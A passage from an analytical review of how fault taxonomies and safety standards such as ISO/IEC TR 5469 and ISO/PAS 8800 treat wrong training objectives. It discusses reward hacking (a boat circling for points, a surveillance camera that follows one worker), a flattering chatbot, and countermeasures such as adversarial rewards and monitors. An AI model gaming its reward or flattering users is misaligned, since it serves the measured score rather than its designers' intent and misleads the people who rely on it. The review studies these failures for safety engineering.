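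The choice of metric does have an entry. Schmitt and colleagues recommend analysing a model with several metrics rather than one, partly to prevent developers from optimising for a single aspect. This could have helped the team that trusted accuracy in the example with rare positive cases. But adding metrics helps only if one of them measures what the others miss. The planner's engineers already had two, delay and discomfort, and neither included the cyclist.

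The list also has an entry on "goal alignment", but it is about requesting data that fit the project's goals. Schmitt and colleagues noticed that their failures fall into three groups: problems with data, limits of the model such as overfitting, and problems of deployment. A wrong objective doesn't fit any of these groups well. They offer the list as a template for teams to adapt, so a team could easily add a row for wrong objectives. They haven't yet shown that the method works in practice and leave this to a later publication.

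### Using the three standards together

Engineers who combine the standards first have to decide which parts of a system each one covers. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025), a case study of an AI system that estimates a battery's charge, begins by separating the parts that ISO 26262 still covers from those that need ISO/PAS 8800.

In *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features*, Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues (2026) at the chipmaker Qualcomm show why the order matters. Their example is a feature that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on motorways. The system might mistake a similar road nearby for the motorway and offer the feature there. Based on its severity, exposure and controllability under ISO 26262, they rate this hazard "QM", meaning that ordinary quality management is enough. Many engineers would stop there,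 but ISO 21448 requires a further look at any hazard that could injure someone and that a driver may fail to control, including this one. The AI component therefore needs safety requirements, and ISO/PAS 8800 guides how engineers derive them.

Abbaspour and colleagues set nine requirements. For example, the system must judge correctly at least 99% of the time whether the car is on a suitable road, with no more than one false classification in ten hours. If its confidence falls below 0.80, it must alert the driver and slow the car. Engineers then compare the remaining risk with a target, such as one undesired event per million kilometres, and tighten the requirements if the risk is too high.

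This comparison is a safeguard against a wrong objective because it counts dangerous events on the road instead of using the model's own score. But the suggested response, raising thresholds or updating the sensors' readings more often, may not fix the underlying cause. Abbaspour and colleagues stress that wrongly accepting a road is the dangerous mistake, yet the 99% requirement, like plain accuracy, counts it the same as wrongly rejecting one. The hourly limit does too. A developer could therefore give both mistakes equal weight when training the model and still follow the specification exactly.

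### Where alignment appears

ISO comes closest to naming the problem of wrong objectives when it mentions value alignment. Mickle and Nelson report that ISO/PAS 8800 defines AI safety as the absence of unreasonable risk from AI errors caused by faults and functional insufficiencies. In a note, ISO acknowledges that many people include value alignment in AI safety, but limits the scope here to physical harm, as in ISO 26262. If the flattering chatbot (C) were installed in a car, its flattery would count as a safety problem only if it could cause physical harm.

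An annex of ISO/PAS 8800 lists "AI alignment" as one of 12 safety-related properties. ISO treats it as a property of the development process, alongside "Justified Design Decisions". An engineer could reasonably cite either property when asking why a team chose its loss function. Abbaspour and colleagues derive requirements from three of the 12 properties (robustness, reliability, and bias and fairness), but not from alignment. The 2024 draft also has a section of about a page called "Alignment of intention". *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (2026), on language models in vehicles, notes that ISO gives value alignment only a few short sections. It finds the solutions in ISO/PAS 8800 and for ISO 21448 incomplete for language models.

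ISO/PAS 8800 therefore does not seem to name a wrong objective as a cause of error, though some of its broad headings can include it. Engineers who already suspect the objective can record the problem under design or requirements. But engineers who use the headings as a checklist will be reminded to examine the data, metrics and hyperparameters, not the loss. ISO could add a reminder to examine the loss in Part 1 of the new standard, which will define the concepts for the whole series.

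## Lists that name reward hacking: ISO/IEC TR 5469 and other safety documents

ISO/PAS 8800 apparently has no heading on rewards, but an older and more general document has an entry called "reward hacking". That document is *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), known as TR 5469, a technical report from ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) for any industry that uses AI in safety systems. According to a BSI proposal for follow-up work, the ISO/PAS 8800 project had already taken inspiration from TR 5469, so the people who wrote the road-vehicle document probably knew of the entry.

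Functional safety is the part of safety that depends on a control system working correctly, such as an emergency stop halting a machine. Mariani (2023), in *Functional Safety and AI technologies*, defines a fault as an abnormal condition, much as ISO 26262 does, and counts operation "in any way other than as required" as a failure. By these definitions, a system with a wrong goal can fail even if nothing in it is abnormal, provided someone has decided what it is required to do.

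### Vague goals and precise rewards

Clause 8 of TR 5469 reviews the literature on properties of AI systems that create risk. The Bureau of Indian Standards published an identical edition in 2024 as *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems*.

ISO/IEC TR 5469 notes in clause 8.4.1 that AI projects may begin with vague specifications or goals, because people often use AI in environments too complex to describe fully. Such vagueness makes it hard to show that a system is safe. It can also undermine the definition of a tolerable level of safety, since what counts as a safety function depends on the specification. The report suggests writing an extremely detailed specification, covering the whole environment (for example with training data), or combining the two.

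Covering the environment in training would have helped with the missed coin (D), where the training levels lacked variety, but not with the boat race (B), where the boat would have earned points for circling no matter how many courses it had trained on.

A reward function also can't be vague, since it returns a definite number for everything the system does. Developers who start with a vague goal have to replace it with a precise reward function before training, and that function may be wrong. Clause 8.4.1 covers the vague goal but not mistakes made in translating it into a reward function.

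A later clause, 9.2.1, comes closer. It explains why AI systems are hard to verify, and states that the choice of training data, together with the definition of the loss function where there is one, replaces a formal specification of behaviour. This answers fairly directly a question that ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 leave unclear, which is whether a training objective belongs to the specification or the implementation. If the loss function stands in for the specification, a badly chosen loss is a bad specification. But ISO/IEC TR 5469 instead concludes that engineers can't trace individual behaviours back to individual requirements. It recommends checks for bias and gaps in the data, but no equivalent check for the loss.

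### The camera that follows people

Clause 8.4.3.1 of ISO/IEC TR 5469, titled "Reward hacking algorithms", describes AI technology that finds a way to "game" its reward function and reach a mathematically better solution. That solution is dangerous if it violates assumptions or constraints of the real situation.

One example of reward hacking is a system that uses a sweeping camera to detect people. It earns very high rewards by detecting people constantly, so it follows them and may miss critical events elsewhere.

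They give no figures, so this example uses invented ones. Suppose the camera watches four zones of a factory for five seconds each and earns one point for every second in which a person is in view. One worker stays in the first zone. The third zone contains a dangerous machine, and in the second case below another worker stands next to it for the whole minute.

| | Sweep all four zones | Follow the first worker |
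|---|---|---|
| Points per minute with one worker | 15 | 60 |
| Points per minute with a second worker at the machine | 30 | 60 |
| Longest time the machine goes unwatched | 15 seconds | The whole minute |

Training will favour following the first worker because it earns more in both cases. When the second worker arrives, the camera can earn twice as much by sweeping, but that is only 30 points, compared with 60 for following the first worker.

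The camera works, the detector is accurate and the program counts the points correctly, so this is objective misspecification, much like the boat race. The designers assumed that time with a person in view would measure how well the camera guards the area, which is true only while the camera keeps sweeping.

Reward hacking comes up again in a note to clause 9.1, in a warning that "validation" has two meanings. People who train models often use the word for checking that training has converged, meaning that the model has stopped improving. Safety engineers use it for checking that a system meets the needs it was built for. ISO and IEC cite reward hacking as an example of why convergence does not guarantee quality, as with the camera, whose training would converge at 60 points a minute.

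The document puts the entry under issues related to learning from the environment, next to an entry on safe exploration, rather than with vague specifications or the choice of metrics. An engineer training a detector on a fixed set of photographs could reasonably skip it, even though that kind of training can also have a wrong objective, as it did for the team that trusted accuracy.

### Two countermeasures

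ISO and IEC propose two ways to counter reward hacking. They cite no experiment with either.

One is an adversarial reward function, an independent system that learns to counter the primary system by checking its claims to a reward. This would work well against a camera that had learned to point at a poster of a person, because the second system could establish that nobody was there.

But the camera in the example reports only people who are really in view, so a second system that only checked whether those reports were true would accept them all. To flag a problem, the second system needs its own information about what the camera is for. A fixed wide-angle camera could supply some, for example by deducting three points for every second in which somebody stands at the machine unwatched. If a worker stood there for the whole minute, following the other worker would then earn 60 − 180 = −120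 points.

But the camera would earn 60 by staying pointed at the machine, so it may now learn to do that and miss anyone who enters a different dangerous zone. The second system would have to adapt again.

The other countermeasure is to train a separate reward function beforehand, based only on the desired outcome and with no direct relationship to the primary system. For example, people could rate recordings of good and bad surveillance, and a network could learn to predict their ratings. The camera would then train with the predicted ratings as its reward.

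This prevents the camera from influencing its own reward, but that wasn't the problem in the example. Whether it helps depends on what the raters see. If they see a plan of the whole factory, they will probably mark the camera down for neglecting three zones, but if they see only its footage, they may rate a steady shot of one worker highly. Ziegler and colleagues had a similar difficulty with labellers who preferred copied summaries.

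Clause 10.2.3 of TR 5469 covers a simpler measure, supervision functions, which use constraints to keep a system within safe limits. For the camera, this could be an ordinary program that turns it towards any zone it hasn't viewed for 20 seconds. Somebody still has to think of the other zones, but the rule would hold whatever the camera had learned, and engineers could test it by the usual methods.

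### Where the entry comes from

The entry on reward hacking has no citation, although ISO and IEC call the clause a literature review. The entry most closely matches *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a research agenda by Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016). Dario Amodei also co-wrote OpenAI's account of the boat race that year.

Amodei and colleagues set out five research problems and traced two of them, reward hacking and harmful side effects, to a wrong objective function. Their running example is a cleaning robot, which may close its eyes if it is rewarded for not seeing any mess. They suggested ten approaches to reward hacking, two of which are the countermeasures in TR 5469.

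| | Amodei and colleagues | TR 5469 |
|---|---|---|
| What goes wrong | The system games its objective with a solution that is literally valid but not what the designer meant | The system games its reward with a solution that is mathematically better but breaks real-world assumptions |
| Adversarial reward functions | The reward becomes an agent that could look for cases the system rates highly and people rate poorly | An independent system verifies reward claims and adapts |
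| Training the reward beforehand | Developers train a fixed reward function, apart from any interaction with the environment | Developers train a decoupled reward function from the desired outcome |

TR 5469 and the 2016 paper both use the term "adversarial reward functions", and the next entry in TR 5469, on safe exploration, has the same name as another of the paper's five problems. The overlap is so specific that the reward hacking entry very probably comes from the paper, either directly or through a later summary. TR 5469's bibliography does not cite the paper, though it lists well over a hundred sources, including dozens of papers on neural networks. The camera example seems to be new.

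TR 5469 leaves out some useful details from the 2016 paper by Amodei and colleagues. In the paper's version of the adversarial approach, people label the suspicious cases, which teaches the second system what the designers wanted. TR 5469 does not mention people. Amodei and colleagues also warned that the checking agent would have to be more powerful, in a subtle sense, than the agent it checks, and that developers who fix a reward in advance can't keep improving it. An engineer who reads only TR 5469 could easily think that both measures are ready to use.

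*Failure Modes in Machine Learning* (Kumar and colleagues, 2019) also includes reward hacking, as one of six unintentional kinds of failure in a list of 17. Attackers cause the other 11. Kumar and colleagues define reward hacking as a reinforcement learning system acting in unintended ways because the stated reward differs from the true reward, which is close to a definition of objective misspecification. Of the lists discussed here, this one names a wrong objective most directly.

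Each entry has a short definition and an example from the literature. For reward hacking, the example is a published collection of cases in which AI systems gamed their objectives. For side effects, it is the cleaning robot of Amodei and colleagues, which knocks over a vase.

TR 5469 and the 2019 list both seem to draw on one research agenda, whose main examples were imaginary, so they should not be treated as separate discoveries of the same problem. One good real case, such as the boat race, is enough to establish that reward hacking happens. But neither list involved counting faults, so neither can show how common reward hacking is compared with, say, bad labels. The 15 poorly designed rewards in muPRL are better evidence that working developers run into something similar, even though most of them probably only slowed learning.

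### Hazards without a failure

In *Hazard Contribution Modes of Machine Learning Components*, Smith, Denney and Pai (2020) sought a way to analyse how a trained component can contribute to danger, including when it has not failed.

They judge an output by three separate standards. It is accurate if it is close enough to a reference value, it has failed if it is further from that value than the requirements allow, and it is unsafe if it crosses a safety threshold. The reference value is the correct answer where one exists. In reinforcement learning, it is the action that earns the most reward. An output can therefore be both accurate and unsafe.

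Smith and colleagues also distinguish expected performance, which developers anticipate from their own tests, from unexpected performance. This gives four modes:

| Mode | Example |
|---|---|
| Expected and accurate | A car measures its distance from lane markings correctly, but roadworks have made those markings obsolete |
| Expected with error | Sensor errors make the edge of the lane seem further away than it is |
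| Unexpected and accurate | An aircraft banks left to avoid a collision because this earns the most reward |
| Unexpected with error | A car misses a pedestrian in dark clothes against a dark background |

The most relevant example is an unmanned aircraft trained with reinforcement learning to avoid collisions. When two aircraft meet head-on, the rules of the air require both to bank right. If one banks left while the other obeys the rule, they both move to the same side and may collide.

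Smith and colleagues suggest several causes, including unbalanced training data and an objective function that does not suitably account for known hazards. These two causes are different problems. If the reward does not account for the rule, banking left may earn the most reward, and the objective is wrong. If the reward penalises breaking the rule but the aircraft rarely met head-on traffic in training, banking left does not earn the most reward. The output then contains an error by their definition and belongs in a different mode.

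A wrong objective fits well under the accurate modes. The planner that passed too close to a cyclist chose the path with the lowest cost, so its output was accurate and hazardous. The CoinRun agent (D) missed the coin and so lost reward, which makes its output an error. Langosco and colleagues use almost the same test to separate misspecified rewards from misgeneralised goals. The test works less well for the reversed sign (A), because the reference is whatever objective the training algorithm uses, and GPT-2's output was excellent when measured against the faulty code.

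An analyst who goes through the four modes has to ask whether the component could be dangerous while doing exactly what its training rewarded, a question that is not on a checklist of failures. Smith and colleagues recommend adding penalties to the objective for known causes of hazards, and using monitors to detect unsafe outputs during operation. The penalties cover only hazards already identified, so the monitors are probably the better protection against an objective that leaves something out.

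Smith and colleagues derived the four modes by reasoning about definitions. They offer their examples as illustrations and don't regard the framework as complete. Every hazard will fit somewhere in it because a component's output is either accurate or not. This follows from how they drew the categories and is not evidence of how often accurate outputs cause harm. They also call the five research problems of Amodei and colleagues "failure modes", so the 2016 agenda had become a kind of fault list within four years.

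### Ladkin's criticism and the planned successor

TR 5469 contains no requirements. Ladkin (2024), in *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems*, points out that it is purely informative, so engineers can ignore its entry on reward hacking without breaching anything. He adds that courts and other organisations still treat such documents as a guide to what the profession considers good practice.

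He mainly criticizes how ISO and IEC divide an AI system. In the wording he quotes, a model holds knowledge and an algorithm queries it, for example to make a prediction. He notes that TR 5469 defines neither term and argues that the division does not fit adaptive control, in which a neural network helps steer a machine. NASA tested this in the 1990s on an MD-11 airliner. The crew gave the usual commands, and a neural network translated them into changes in engine thrust.

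According to the quoted text, the algorithm contains little knowledge of the application's goals. Ladkin replies that an adaptive controller contains all of that knowledge, and that it outputs commands to the machine, not predictions. The difference matters for wrong objectives because engineers can check a prediction against what happened, but can judge a command only if they know what the machine was supposed to do.

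Part of this criticism applies to wording that ISO and IEC have since changed. The published clause divides the system into a model and its parameters, and places knowledge about the objective mostly in the parameters. This description is more accurate for a trained network, where the weights determine the behaviour. But the clause covers the goal a system has learned, and gives little guidance on how engineers should check the goal they wrote down.

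Ladkin's own proposal is to establish which queries a system will send to its model, and then to argue that the model's outputs are accurate. He means accurate about the real world, which is a stricter standard than accuracy as measured by a reward. Even this would not catch the fault in the camera that follows people, because its outputs are correct for everyone in view and the fault is in where it points.

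He comes closer to the problem when he mentions research by D'Amour and colleagues on underspecified networks. He considers this research highly relevant to judging a model's accuracy. Google DeepMind attributes misgeneralised goals to underspecification.

ISO and IEC are now preparing a successor, TS 22440, in three parts. According to DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, Part 1 will set requirements on the "properties, risk factors" and methods of AI in safety functions, for use with existing functional safety standards. BSI's *New Work Item Proposal* describes Part 2, which will give guidance on the same subjects, and explains that experts on AI and on functional safety are writing the series together. Part 3 will contain examples.

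The ISO 22440 series was still unfinished in mid-2026. ISO/IEC registered Part 1 as a project on 6 May 2024, and the comment period on the committee draft of Part 3 closed on 11 April 2026. Slides from a June 2026 workshop, ELISA's *Facilitated feedback and discussion and comparison of markets views of AI-based tooling* (2026), list the series as a draft.

It is not yet clear whether the specification will keep the entry on reward hacking from ISO/IEC TR 5469. The published scopes of Parts 1 and 2 include risk factors, the heading the entry appears under in TR 5469, but mention neither rewards nor objectives. If the entry goes into Part 1, engineers might have to address it before they claim to follow the specification, while in Part 2 it would remain advice. TR 5469 was still current in August 2026 and contained the camera example and both countermeasures.

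## How collecting and defining faults shapes the taxonomies

TR 5469 has an entry for reward hacking, which ISO and IEC included without counting bug reports, while several teams that read hundreds of reports have no such category. The table below shows where the four test examples fit in the main taxonomies and standards. "Named" means that the wording of a category describes what went wrong, such as a sign error or a badly designed reward. "Broad" means that a labeller could put the example under a more general heading, and "none" means that it has no obvious place. The ISO documents are rated as if the same thing had happened in a car or another safety system.

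| Taxonomy or standard | A: reversed sign | B: boat race | C: flattering chatbot | D: missed coin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beizer, 1990 | Named: sign error | Broad: requirements | Broad: requirements | Broad: incomplete specification |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2018 | Broad: others | Broad: model parameter | Broad: model parameter | None |
| Islam and colleagues, 2019 | Broad: coding | Broad: processing | Broad: processing | Broad: data |
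| Humbatova and colleagues, 2020 | Named: loss calculation | Broad: choice of loss | Broad: choice of loss | Broad: training data quality |
| Nikanjam and colleagues, 2021 | Broad: loss function | None | None | None |
| *muPRL*, 2024 | None | Named: suboptimal reward | Named: suboptimal reward | Broad: starting state |
| Agent taxonomies (Mehil Shah; Cemri) | None | None | None | None |
| ISO 26262 | Broad: systematic fault | None | None | Broad: systematic fault |
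| ISO 21448 | None | Broad: insufficiency of specification | Broad: insufficiency of specification | Broad: either kind of insufficiency |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Broad: systematic error | Broad: requirements or design | Broad: requirements or design | Broad: data |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | Broad: fault | Named: reward hacking | Named: reward hacking | Broad: vague specification |

The boat race (B) has a named category in two of the 11 rows, and the missed coin (D) has none. The reversed sign (A) also has a named category in only two rows, which is odd for a plain coding bug. It has so few mainly because researchers who study deep learning faults usually discard mistakes that could happen in any program.

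Several cells in the table are debatable. Raising a reward R is mathematically the same as lowering a loss −R, so a labeller could put the boat under the choice of loss function in the 2020 taxonomy. The same reasoning would work for the merged taxonomy of Nikanjam and colleagues, which includes the loss function faults from the earlier one. The table lists "none" for them because they dismissed survey comments about reward functions as not directly related to faults in programs.

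The "none" for A in *muPRL* is based on the assumption that the labellers would have treated the reversed sign as a general coding error. Because the mistake was in the reward, they could also reasonably have labelled it "suboptimal reward function". D fits in ISO 26262 only because ISO has stated that training can introduce systematic faults. The road-vehicle standards would cover C only if the flattery could injure someone.

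The agent taxonomies have no category for any of the four examples because those problems arose in training, and these taxonomies deal with the software around a finished model. A labeller might still call an agent disobedient if it behaved like the boat.

### The boat race as a forum post

Before researchers write any categories, they make many of the decisions that keep wrong objectives out of a taxonomy. Suppose a developer uses TensorFlow to train an agent on the boat-racing game CoastRunners, sees the boat circling in a lagoon, and asks about it on Stack Overflow. The developer can only see the problem by watching the boat, because the score looks excellent.

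Zhang and colleagues, Humbatova and colleagues and the *muPRL* team all left out posts with "how" in the title. Someone whose agent steers a boat in circles while its score keeps rising might naturally title a post "How do I stop my agent going round in circles?" This rule would exclude that post, but would keep the same post if it were titled "Boat circles in lagoon while score keeps rising".

The post then needs an accepted answer, which Humbatova and colleagues required so they could be sure somebody had investigated the fault in depth and solved it. Somebody might well suggest rewarding progress along the course, but there are several reasonable ways to do that, and the developer has to train the agent again to find out whether the suggestion works. By then the developer may have forgotten about the post. By contrast, someone whose program crashes can try a correction and accept the answer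 within minutes.

Selecting questions by popularity also affects which faults enter a taxonomy. Humbatova and colleagues found 9,935 suitable questions about TensorFlow and kept the 1,000 most viewed. Thousands of programmers may search for the same error message, but hardly anyone will search for a problem specific to one system, such as a reward that leads a boat-racing agent to circle in a lagoon.

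If the post gets this far, researchers have to label its root cause. Islam and colleagues would discard it, because the answer does not correct the use of a library. Humbatova and colleagues' label would depend largely on the code in the post. If it includes a custom reward function, they could label the cause as a badly chosen loss. If the program just reads the game's own score, there is no faulty line, and they might mark the cause as "unclear". Nikanjam and colleagues would probably place the problem outside their scope. Of these studies, only *muPRL* has a category made for it.

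The developer might instead repair the reward without asking anyone and commit the change to GitHub with the message "Reward progress along the course". Humbatova and colleagues would miss the change because the message contains neither "fix" nor "solve". If a user had requested the change as a new feature of agent software, Mehil Shah and colleagues would have discarded the request.

A wrong objective would often leave no record. Jahangirova and colleagues point out that developers very often commit a deep learning model to GitHub only once it performs well, so earlier attempts never appear there. A developer who never notices the wrong objective would also think the model performs well, and would upload it with the fault still in it.

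These filters can have a large combined effect even if each one is mild. Suppose, with invented figures, that a study uses five filters, and that each keeps half of the wrong objectives and nine tenths of the wrongly shaped arrays. About 3% of the wrong objectives (0.5⁵) and 59% of the array faults (0.9⁵) would remain. If the two faults were equally common at the start, array faults would now be about 19 times as common as wrong objectives.

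Each filter is sensible for its purpose, because labelling every vague complaint would be impractical. But the final counts can mislead readers who take them as a picture of what goes wrong in practice. The contrast between the interviews and the mined material in the 2020 study suggests that the filters bias the result.

### Is a wrong objective a fault?

With looser filters, a labeller would see more posts like the one about the boat, but would still have to decide whether each describes a fault or just a wrong objective.

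The argument against calling a wrong objective a fault is that the program does what its specification requires, so nothing in it is broken. The specification needs correcting, and that belongs to requirements engineering, the separate discipline of finding out what a system should do. Keeping wrong objectives separate from faults also makes labelling easier, because two people can usually agree on whether code computes a given formula but may never agree on whether a chatbot is too agreeable.

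However, this argument needs a specification that is separate from the code. In many projects the reward function exists only as code, so the code meets its specification whatever it contains. Even a reversed sign would then not be a fault, which is absurd. One can call it a fault only by appealing to what the designers meant, and the boat's reward was not what its designers meant either.

Ziegler and colleagues had a formula to compare their code with, while the boat's designers had only the game score. Using this difference to defend treating the two cases differently would make the status of a mistake depend on whether somebody had written down the intended objective.

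The point about separate disciplines is stronger, but it supports giving wrong objectives their own category rather than leaving them out. A developer who sees the boat circling doesn't yet know whether the reward, the code or the training is the cause, and would benefit from a list that covers all three.

The main argument on the other side is that people judge a service by what they intended it to do. Avižienis and colleagues take this position, and Humbatova and colleagues come close to it. On its own, this standard counts too many systems as faulty. Nearly every developer would like a photograph sorter to be right every time, so a sorter with 97% accuracy would be faulty even if nobody could build a better one. Humbatova and colleagues avoid this problem by also requiring a human mistake. The boat's designers made such a mistake when they chose the score.

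The older classifications counted wrong requirements, but they are weaker support than they appear because NASA's inspectors had requirements documents to read. Developers rarely write such a document for a loss function, so a modern labeller would have to work out the intention from a forum post or a commit message.

People can also disagree about what they want, as OpenAI's trial users and expert testers did over the flattering chatbot. A labeller would have to record whose intention counted. Some labels would remain disputable, but labellers already disagree about more ordinary faults.

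On balance, it seems better to count wrong objectives as faults and give them their own category, so that a reader who disagrees can subtract them.

### Design, data or neither

The missed coin (D) raises a different problem because the objective was right. The best reason to call it a data fault is that changing a few training levels greatly reduced the failure. Yet the levels contained no errors, and any training set has coincidences that nobody thought of.

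One could also blame the design, since a different network or training method might have learned to look for the coin from the same levels. *A Systematic Survey on Debugging Techniques for Machine Learning Systems* (Nguyen, Tian and colleagues, 2025) adds a category to the 2020 taxonomy that would combine the two explanations. This category, "data and model compatibility", is defined as a mismatch between the data and the model's inductive bias, its built-in tendency to learn some patterns rather than others. The survey's examples are ordinary, such as wrong data types and dimensions, but the definition would also fit an agent that learns "go right" more readily than "get the coin".

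A third possibility is that it is neither. If nobody could have foreseen the coincidence, it is hard to find a human mistake, and Humbatova and colleagues' definition does not apply. This seems too lenient on the developer in the coin example, since looking at a few dozen levels would show that the coin is always in the same place. It may be right for a large dataset in which the coincidence is a faint pattern in the background of photographs.

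"Data" is probably the best label for the cause, but it leaves out the goal the agent learned. If a taxonomy recorded symptoms separately, as Mehil Shah and colleagues did, it could list "training data" as the cause and "pursues another goal" as the symptom. The 2020 taxonomy covers only causes, so it has no place for the symptom.

### What testing and debugging tools inherit

Tool builders use the taxonomies as lists of faults to look for. For DeepCrime, the tool that plants artificial faults, Humbatova and colleagues derived 35 mutation operators: 27 from the 2020 taxonomy, five from the data of Islam and colleagues and three from the data of Zhang and colleagues. They have implemented 24 of them. They skipped faults that always cause a crash, since any test would detect those, which should have favoured silent faults such as wrong objectives.

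Only one of DeepCrime's operators changes the loss function, replacing it with another that the user picks or the tool selects at random. DeepCrime trains the original and the altered program 20 times each and compares their accuracy or another fixed measure. It counts the change as detected by the tests if the difference is statistically significant and at least half a standard deviation.

Many swapped losses were easy to detect in the five systems that Humbatova and colleagues tried. In a speaker-recognition program, an average of 79% of the training inputs exposed the swap. Of the 13 mutants that the researchers classed as trivial, 12 had swapped losses. These losses ruin a model, whereas the boat's reward led to an excellent score. A test suite could therefore catch every swapped loss and still miss a reward like the boat's.

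The comparison can even make a wrong objective look like an improvement to a developer who trusts accuracy. In the earlier example with 5 positive cases among 100, planting a fault that replaces the weighted loss with an unweighted one raises accuracy from 89% to 95%, but the resulting model never finds a positive case. None of the 35 operators changes the performance metric, presumably because DeepCrime needs a fixed metric to compare the two programs.

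Benchmarks of real faults could in principle do better, since their faults aren't invented. Jahangirova and colleagues examined 490 faults from five benchmarks and found 305 suitable for study. They checked whether the faulty code, the correction and the training data matched the original post or commit, and whether the data were realistic. Only 47 of the 305 faults (15.4%) met all four conditions. They then relaxed the two data conditions for faults in array shapes, tried to reproduce the resulting 90 faults, and succeeded with 49.

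Some of the mismatches affect the objective. One developer on Stack Overflow had used categorical cross-entropy as the loss, but the "faulty" version in the benchmark uses binary cross-entropy, and its output has 3,557 values rather than nine. It would be wrong to count the binary loss as a developer's mistake, because the developer didn't choose it.

The benchmarks also consist largely of tasks where the right answer is not in doubt. More than 70% of the 305 faults are in programs that sort inputs into classes. Of 90 faults that involve well-known datasets, 52 involve MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and the purpose of a program that reads digits is clear.

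The test for reproducing a fault would exclude the boat in any case. Unless the fault causes a crash, the worst of 20 runs with the correction must be at least as good as the best of 20 runs without it. A corrected boat that finished the race would presumably earn fewer points than the circling one, so the correction would appear to make performance worse if the game score were the measure.

Nguyen and colleagues compared debugging research with the faults that developers encounter. They narrowed 486 papers to 96 and matched each with the fault types of the 2020 taxonomy. They found no papers addressing 46.9% of the fault types. These types accounted for 52.6% of the faults from GitHub and 70.3% of those from the interviews, so research seems to neglect the problems developers raise in interviews more than those they post on GitHub. The matching is approximate, since mislabelled data appear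 among both the covered and the uncovered faults.

The survey covers loss functions but not "wrong performance metric", and even its coverage of loss functions is of limited help with wrong objectives. DeepDiagnosis, one of the tools in the survey, can identify an incorrect loss function, but it relies on eight symptoms of training problems, such as weights that stop changing or accuracy that stagnates. An agent that steadily gets better at collecting points may show none of these symptoms, even if points are the wrong objective. Nguyen and colleagues also excluded papers that propose new training algorithms without a debugging technique, which would have left out much of the work by AI safety researchers on learning rewards from human judgements.

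Ahmed et al. tested how closely artificial faults resemble real ones, using 86 real faults from four datasets. They trained each model five times and estimated, for every test input t, the probability p_F(t) that it exposes the real fault and the probability p_M(t) that it exposes a mutant. Their main measure is

coupling strength = Σ min( p_M(t), p_F(t) ) / Σ p_M(t)

Suppose two test inputs expose a mutant with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2, and the real fault with probabilities 0.4 and 0.6. The coupling strength is then (0.4 + 0.2) / (0.8 + 0.2) = 0.6. A value of 1 would mean that every input exposes the real fault at least as often as it exposes the mutant. DeepCrime's mutants had the highest median coupling for 56 of the 86 faults, ahead of those from a tool that alters models after training.

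This is good evidence that DeepCrime imitates the faults in these datasets, but the datasets contain few faults that resemble a wrong objective. The 24 faults sampled from one dataset, defect4ML, have 25 category entries, two of which are for loss functions. One of these loss function faults is in a program that learns the Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die by fixed rules. Every version of this program, faulty or not, had perfect accuracy, so Ahmed et al. had to compare losses to see any difference.

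Across all four datasets, loss functions account for 20 of 151 entries, or 13%, which is well above their share of the mined faults in 2020. This probably doesn't mean that such faults have become more common, because Ahmed et al. removed faults that cause crashes, which raises the share of everything else. Two of the datasets also overlap, since 34 of the 52 faults in DeepFD came from DeepLocalize, according to Jahangirova and colleagues. An input exposes a fault only if the faulty model's output differs from a known correct label, so the 20 entries mostly concern loss functions that serve an agreed goal poorly.

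### Telling "rare" from "unrecorded"

Wrong objectives may be scarce in these sources because they are rare, or because people seldom record them where researchers look. To find out which, researchers could apply the same labels to other kinds of evidence.

Researchers could collect such faults from incident reports. OpenAI's accounts of the flattering chatbot describe what the company wanted, what it rewarded and how it discovered the mismatch, which is more than most forum posts contain. But companies publish such reports mainly about serious and visible failures, so researchers can't use them to tell how common the problem is.

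A random sample of training logs would include runs that went well and runs that nobody complained about, which would give researchers a denominator for fault rates. But logs record the reward, not what the developers wanted, so the developers would have to write that down before training, and somebody would have to compare it with what the trained model does.

Jahangirova and colleagues similarly propose studies of developers at work that record the intermediate stages of a model. They present these as future work and warn that such studies are very expensive and need careful planning.

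Some studies have partly addressed this sampling problem. Humbatova and colleagues added interviews to their mined material, and the collection of 3,607 reports of misbehaving agents includes incidents that nobody had solved. But neither study sampled training runs at random.

If labellers found wrong objectives in 5% of logged runs but in almost no forum posts about the same kind of program, the gap would come mostly from how faults are recorded. If they found hardly any in either source, the software engineers who left the category out would have been largely right that it matters little in practice.

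The sample would have to be fairly large. If 1% of training runs had a wrong objective, a random sample of 300 would contain none about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05), so 300 runs without one would be good evidence that the share is below 1%. The 27 faults of Nikanjam and colleagues would be too few to support that conclusion even if they were a random sample, because with a true share of 10%, a sample of that size would still contain no wrong objective about 6% of the time.
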